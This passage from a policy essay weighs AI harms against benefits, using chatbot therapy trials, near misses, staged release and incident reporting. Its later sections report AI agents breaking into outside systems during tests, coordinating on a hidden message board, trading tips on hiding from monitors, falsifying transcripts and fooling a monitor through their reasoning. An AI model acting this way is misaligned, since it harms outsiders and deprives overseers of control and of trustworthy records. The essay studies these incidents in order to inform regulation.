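The paper's figures also allow a rough check on the 200,000 people helped. At the start, 28 per cent of Kai's users had anxiety above the clinical cut-off. Of these, 56.5 per cent had dropped below it by the end, compared with 7.3 per cent of similar students on the waiting list. Applied to the 28 per cent, that difference is about 14 in every 100 users, or 140,000 in a million. The hypothetical figure is the right order of magnitude if the public would benefit as much as these students did.

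The trial provides no such check on the deaths, because at 20 deaths per million users, only 0.007 deaths would be expected among its 336 students. Shoshani and colleagues also excluded anyone with psychosis, acute suicidal thoughts or current psychiatric treatment, and clinicians reviewed risky conversations as they happened. These precautions were sensible, but they removed most of the people and situations in which grave harm was likely.

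The trial also did not establish how long the relief lasts, and the verdict in the worked example depends on that. Most of the benefits were still present three months after treatment ended, but Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35 per cent of each group had dropped out by then. The students reported their own outcomes and knew which treatment they had received.

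Other trials suggest smaller benefits. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect, and a stricter statistical method could not rule out zero effect. The reduction in anxiety was not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few reported much about safety.

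A good safety record may also depend on the staff behind the chatbot. In Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder received either the chatbot Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot. But staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correct 13 inappropriate answers. Therabot had 106 users, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). At 15 interventions per 106 users, a service with a million similar patients would need about 140,000 safety interventions. A company that sold the chatbot without the staff would be selling something the trial did not test.

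### Objections to adding up

A design can have a good total score even if one group bears most of the harm. Suppose 50,000 of the million users have a severe mental illness, and this group accounts for 16 of the 20 deaths but only 5,000 of the people helped. With *w* at 4,000, the current design is worth 179,000 to the other users and −59,000 to this group. A regulator should therefore weigh each group separately where it can, as doctors now do with natalizumab. Keeping the severely ill away from the chatbot would score higher than the safer design's 160,000. This is difficult because people can hide an illness or not know they have one, and some have nowhere else to turn.

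Compensation can partly make up for the harm to victims nobody could have identified in advance, although money is a poor remedy for a death. Since the 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. The vaccines stay on sale, and the people who benefit from them pay for the compensation. An AI company could finance a similar fund.

A deeper objection is that small benefits to many people can never justify letting one person suffer gravely. In a famous 1998 example, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a television technician who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think it should interrupt the match at once, however many millions are watching. On this view, no number of slightly happier users could justify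 the 20 deaths.

The usual reply is that the chatbot's users face a risk, whereas the technician is already suffering. On average, each user has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying because of the chatbot and a 1 in 5 chance of feeling better. People accept comparable risks when they drive to see a friend. This reply is convincing only if users know the risk and can refuse it. It fails once the system has flagged a particular user as suicidal, because that person is then in much the same position as the technician, and the company can intervene with little burden on everyone else.

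Some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all. The EU's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material applies however popular a system is, and some lawyers argue that no benefit to others can offset a violation of a fundamental right. Legislators can ban certain harms outright and weigh only the rest, as governments did when they banned blinding lasers by name. They cannot ban every harm, because almost any useful system will occasionally contribute to a serious injury.

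### Who holds the evidence of benefit

Developers have the data and the motive to show that their products help, so a trial needs safeguards against bias. Shoshani and colleagues report that in the trial of the chatbot Kai, an assistant with no ties to the developer ran the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which group was which.

The evidence for the chatbot Ash is much weaker. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used data from Ash's developer, Slingshot AI. It found a large fall in depression, of 0.80 standard deviations, but had no control group, and many people who seek help when they feel worst would have improved anyway. The analysis covered only 305 of 1,808 user records and excluded people at active risk of suicide, so it can't fully support the title's claim of safety.

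Evidence from outside the companies is thin. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a RAND survey in which 13.1 per cent of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7 per cent of those had found it at least somewhat helpful. This is some evidence of benefit, but users can also be grateful for flattery or bad advice. The evidence on harm is no better. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) catalogued 22 types of harm from 119 papers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), they concluded that it was still unclear how often problems such as flattery and false answers occur or how they affect users.

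Medicines regulators have long faced the same problem, since drug companies run most drug trials. They require companies to register trials in advance, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide, and they can inspect the trial data. They also don't count a benefit until the company has demonstrated it. AI regulators could adopt that last rule without waiting for better trials. It would be hard on small developers who can't afford a large study, which is a reason for governments to fund some trials rather than accept unproven benefits.

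### Who should do the weighing

The choice of *w* is a moral judgement, and people may accept it from one organisation but not from another. In 1973 Ford sent American safety regulators an analysis of a proposed rule to prevent fires when cars roll over. It put the cost of the changes at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, valuing each death avoided at $200,000. The analysis became notorious as proof that Ford put a price on its customers' lives, although the $200,000 figure came from the regulators. People were surely outraged partly because Ford stood to save the money.

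An AI company has the same conflict of interest, so it should supply the data but not decide how much weight to give harm against benefit. Users can judge whether mild relief is worth a small known risk, but a suicidal 15-year-old cannot. Juries are independent, but each hears from one bereaved family and none of the people the product helped, and different juries may reach opposite verdicts on the same design.

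A public regulator is the best candidate to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, provided it consults the people who bear the risk. An obesity implant missed its main target in a trial, but the FDA approved it in 2015, partly because a survey showed that some patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. A regulator of therapy chatbots could ask users, people with severe mental illness and bereaved families how they would choose between the two designs. It should then publish the weight it adopts. The US Department of Transportation already does this for road safety. It valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024, and anyone who thinks the figure too low can argue for a higher one.

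## Harms that observation finds too late

The main objection to judging AI by observed harm is that someone must be hurt first. A regulator can publish how much weight it gives to a death, but it can't apply that standard until a product has killed someone. The makers of the drug natalizumab acted quickly, but even they suspended sales only after patients had developed a brain infection.

The objection is weak when a harm appears quickly and is easy to fix. If an airline's chatbot misquotes the refund rules, the airline will hear about it within days and can repay the first few customers. The objection is much stronger when the first case is a catastrophe, when the system does harm that takes years to appear or does a little harm to each of many people, or when the developer has replaced the system before the evidence arrives.

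### Where better data would help

A clean record is weak evidence that an AI system won't cause a rare catastrophe, just as it is weak evidence that a driverless car won't have a fatal crash. More thorough records of catastrophes would not help, because there is nothing to record before the first one, but records of smaller failures might.

Better data would only partly help with slow harms. Doctors had been prescribing diethylstilbestrol, the drug in the *Sindell* case, to prevent miscarriage for about thirty years when researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Such a delay is worse when a product spreads quickly. If the number of users doubles every year and a harm takes five years to appear, 32 times as many people will be using the product when the first users fall ill. Good records would reveal the pattern sooner once people fell ill, but could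 not shorten the five years. Evidence about benefits can arrive much earlier. A trial had found by 1953 that diethylstilbestrol did not prevent miscarriage, so a regulator who insisted on proof of benefit could have prevented many of the cancers without knowing about them.

Better data would help most with harm that is spread thinly. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of applicants from most districts but 59.5 per cent of equally creditworthy applicants from one group of postcodes. That is one extra refusal for every 200 applicants, which no individual applicant could detect. With a million applicants in each group, the gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The lender already has the figures, but outsiders cannot see them.

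An AI system can also be replaced before anyone discovers the harm it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 intruded into an outside computer system in January 2026. Anthropic found the intrusion only in August, when it had newer models that it had trained differently, and it investigated this case less deeply than those involving more recent models.

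Collecting data faster would help, as would testing old findings on new models. Anthropic replayed a decisive moment from another incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had continued an attack. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of the replays, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 85 per cent. Another new model, Opus 5, held back every time, but almost never in replays of a different incident. One good result from a new model is therefore not enough to dismiss evidence from older models.

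### Near misses and the intrusions of 2026

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. The near miss killed nobody and provided most of the information needed to prevent the crash.

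In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

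Anthropic then searched its own records and found four intrusions during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Not every case of this kind involved an accidental connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

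Neither company intended the intrusions. The table also includes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, which Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) describes. The Hugging Face figures come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Event | Harm to outsiders | Signs that it could have been worse |
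|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | They ran code on 41 servers and copied private code | They also reached passwords and some internal data |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | 15 systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | Programmers everywhere use the site where it appeared, which removed it within an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's | It copied users' records and deleted an account | It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded |
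| An internal Anthropic model attacks outside systems | It got into one | It stopped on realizing the target was real, but carried on in most replays |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | It changed settings and read one person's data | It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | They made over 15,000 edits to a largely dormant site | They exchanged tips on hacking and on hiding from human monitors |

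The first five events were harms, because the victims lost control of their data or systems, but they were also near misses for something worse. The wiki episode did little damage and is best treated as a warning. The wiki's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A single label per event can't show that an event was both a harm and a near miss, so a database should record the actual harm and the plausible worst outcome separately.

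Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots". One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought the attack on Hugging Face might be the last such warning. Nobody can know whether it will be the last, but these warnings are valuable only if people act on them.

All six events arose in testing or other internal work, and the victims did not have to be customers. A standard limited to products on sale would miss all six. A standard should cover any activity that can harm outsiders, as safety law covers a factory's boiler tests.

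California's reporting law, SB 53, may have the same gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) are less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

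Their reading fits the law's wording better, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But they doubt that the break-in meets the condition about catastrophe. They also object that the duty to report should not depend on a company knowing what an incident means, because the report is supposed to help people find out. California did not need a report to sue OpenAI over the break-in, but by then the attack was public.

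### How well tests predict behaviour

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, because they could foresee the injuries. The EU AI Act also relies on foresight. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act combines precaution, meaning action against severe harm before the science is certain, with proportionality. Providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The protection this gives people depends on how well anyone can predict what a system will do.

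The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers made the same count in real conversations. For the newest model, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results.

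When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54 per cent of the time in the same categories, barely better than chance. The simulation's predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. In the worst case, the researchers predicted 1.7 instances of one form of cheating per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

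The simulation's predictions were only slightly better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. They were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those.

A fivefold error matters a great deal when a forecast is close to the limit. Suppose a similar method predicted that 12 in every 100,000 questions to the pharmacy's chatbot would end with a child needing treatment. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.4 to 60, so the forecast could not establish that the chatbot was safer than the leaflet, whose figure is 15. A forecast of 500 would be reason enough not to release the chatbot, because the true figure would still be at least 100. Williams and colleagues also measured misbehaviour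 rather than injury, and left out business customers and coding agents.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) attributes part of this gap between test scores and real use to tests that ignore who is asking. Advice on cutting calories, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

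Anthropic did not foresee from its pre-release audits that its models would behave as badly as they did in the intrusions. It later built a test resembling the intrusions, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, so the behaviour was easy to find once testers knew what to look for. Anthropic cautions that the test actively provokes bad behaviour, and says it does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

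Predicting a harm correctly does not by itself prevent it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a released model that destroyed users' data after OpenAI had warned of the risk.

### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a few people first and widens access in steps. A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will halt the process. Medical researchers have used such rules for decades. An independent committee examines a trial's results at planned times and recommends stopping if harm crosses a boundary the researchers set at the start. In 2002 an American trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women ended about three years early because breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary.

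Fixing the stopping rule beforehand makes it harder for a company to find reasons to continue. It also helps prevent the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly. If researchers apply the usual 5 per cent significance test at each of five looks, a harmless product has about a 14 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, so each look needs a stricter test.

Suppose the pharmacy's regulator sets a limit of 15 poisonings per 100,000 questions and checks the total three times. The last two columns show the chance that each check, taken alone, would lead to a pause.

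| Questions so far | Poisonings expected at the limit | Pause at | Chance if the true rate is at the limit | Chance if it is twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3 | 8 | 1% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 15 | 25 | 1% | 84% |
| 500,000 | 75 | 96 | 1% | Over 99% |

A chatbot at twice the limit would probably pass the first check and would poison about 30 children by the second. If the pharmacy released it to everyone at once and received 10 million questions in a year, the chatbot would poison 3,000. Staged release greatly reduces the number of people hurt, but not to zero.

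The method works only for harm that appears during a stage. A three-month trial would not have linked diethylstilbestrol to cancer. Any stopping rule for a downloadable model has to apply before the model is published. Where a single case of harm would be a catastrophe, the rule has to be triggered by something that happens before the harm. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

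OpenAI had early warnings but left it to staff to decide whether to act on them. According to Axios, a monitoring tool flagged on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later accepted that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after someone had notified the FBI.

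Monitoring also has to continue after release to catch what the earlier stages missed. OpenAI uses AI models to search past conversations for signs of users' moods worsening and to consider whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. This can uncover problems that nobody had thought to list, but it will miss harm that users enjoy, such as flattery.

The systems under observation can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor flagged about half. Regulators who rely on records therefore need records that the AI system can't edit, and monitors that judge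 its actions separately from its explanations.

### Reasons not to look

A standard that penalizes recorded harm gives companies a reason not to record it. They can keep quiet about incidents, define them narrowly or avoid looking for them.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it. As Nolan recounts, unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The second point has some merit, since the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model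 misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, introduced six new reports and a voluntary standard, which the company can change when it becomes inconvenient.

A company can change how it classifies an incident even when it is open about what happened. In July, Anthropic described its first three intrusions as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If companies had to report only misbehaviour by models, Anthropic would not have had to report any of the three under its July description.

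Whether a developer finds these harms depends most on whether it searches for them. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That review missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. Within weeks, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems.

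Suppose two companies each have 20 intrusions. One searches all its records and reports 20, while the other searches a tenth of them and reports 2. Anyone who ranks them by reports will think the second company is ten times safer. Companies should therefore have to state how many records they searched and how, and regulators should treat companies more severely for failing to search than for finding intrusions. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. They propose minimum standards, confidentiality, and periodic reports in which companies could combine and anonymize incidents.

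### Protected reporting and outside audit

Aviation has the best-known model of protected reporting. After the TWA crash, the United States created a confidential system for reporting near misses, which began operating in 1976. NASA runs the system because the agency has no power to punish pilots. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

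People report more when they are protected. In 2001 Denmark made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and free from punishment, and the number rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. It is harder to prove that more reporting prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved.

Evidence from medicine suggests that reporting is not enough to find harm. In a 2007 study, researchers read the case notes from 1,006 admissions to an English hospital and compared them with the hospital's incident reports. They found 110 admissions in which a safety incident had harmed the patient, of which staff had reported only six. The equivalent for AI companies is to let outsiders examine a random sample of transcripts.

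Protection designed for pilots would be too generous to an AI company that had ignored repeated warnings. A regulator could promise not to fine a company based on a report, but still act on other evidence. Victims should keep their right to sue. Employees also need protection, since they may know about incidents their company would prefer not to report.

METR's work for OpenAI shows how much an audit depends on its terms. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and it could redact non-public information. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important beyond what the report disclosed, and praised it for supplying more data when asked. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected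 some of its drafting and redaction choices.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to stay in the company's good graces. METR's admission supports his claim, although its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. Anthropic has since given METR better terms for investigating its own four intrusions, with at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

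METR has proposed that all AI companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Auditors would be more independent if a regulator chose them and the law gave them a right of access, because they would no longer need a company's goodwill to be invited back.
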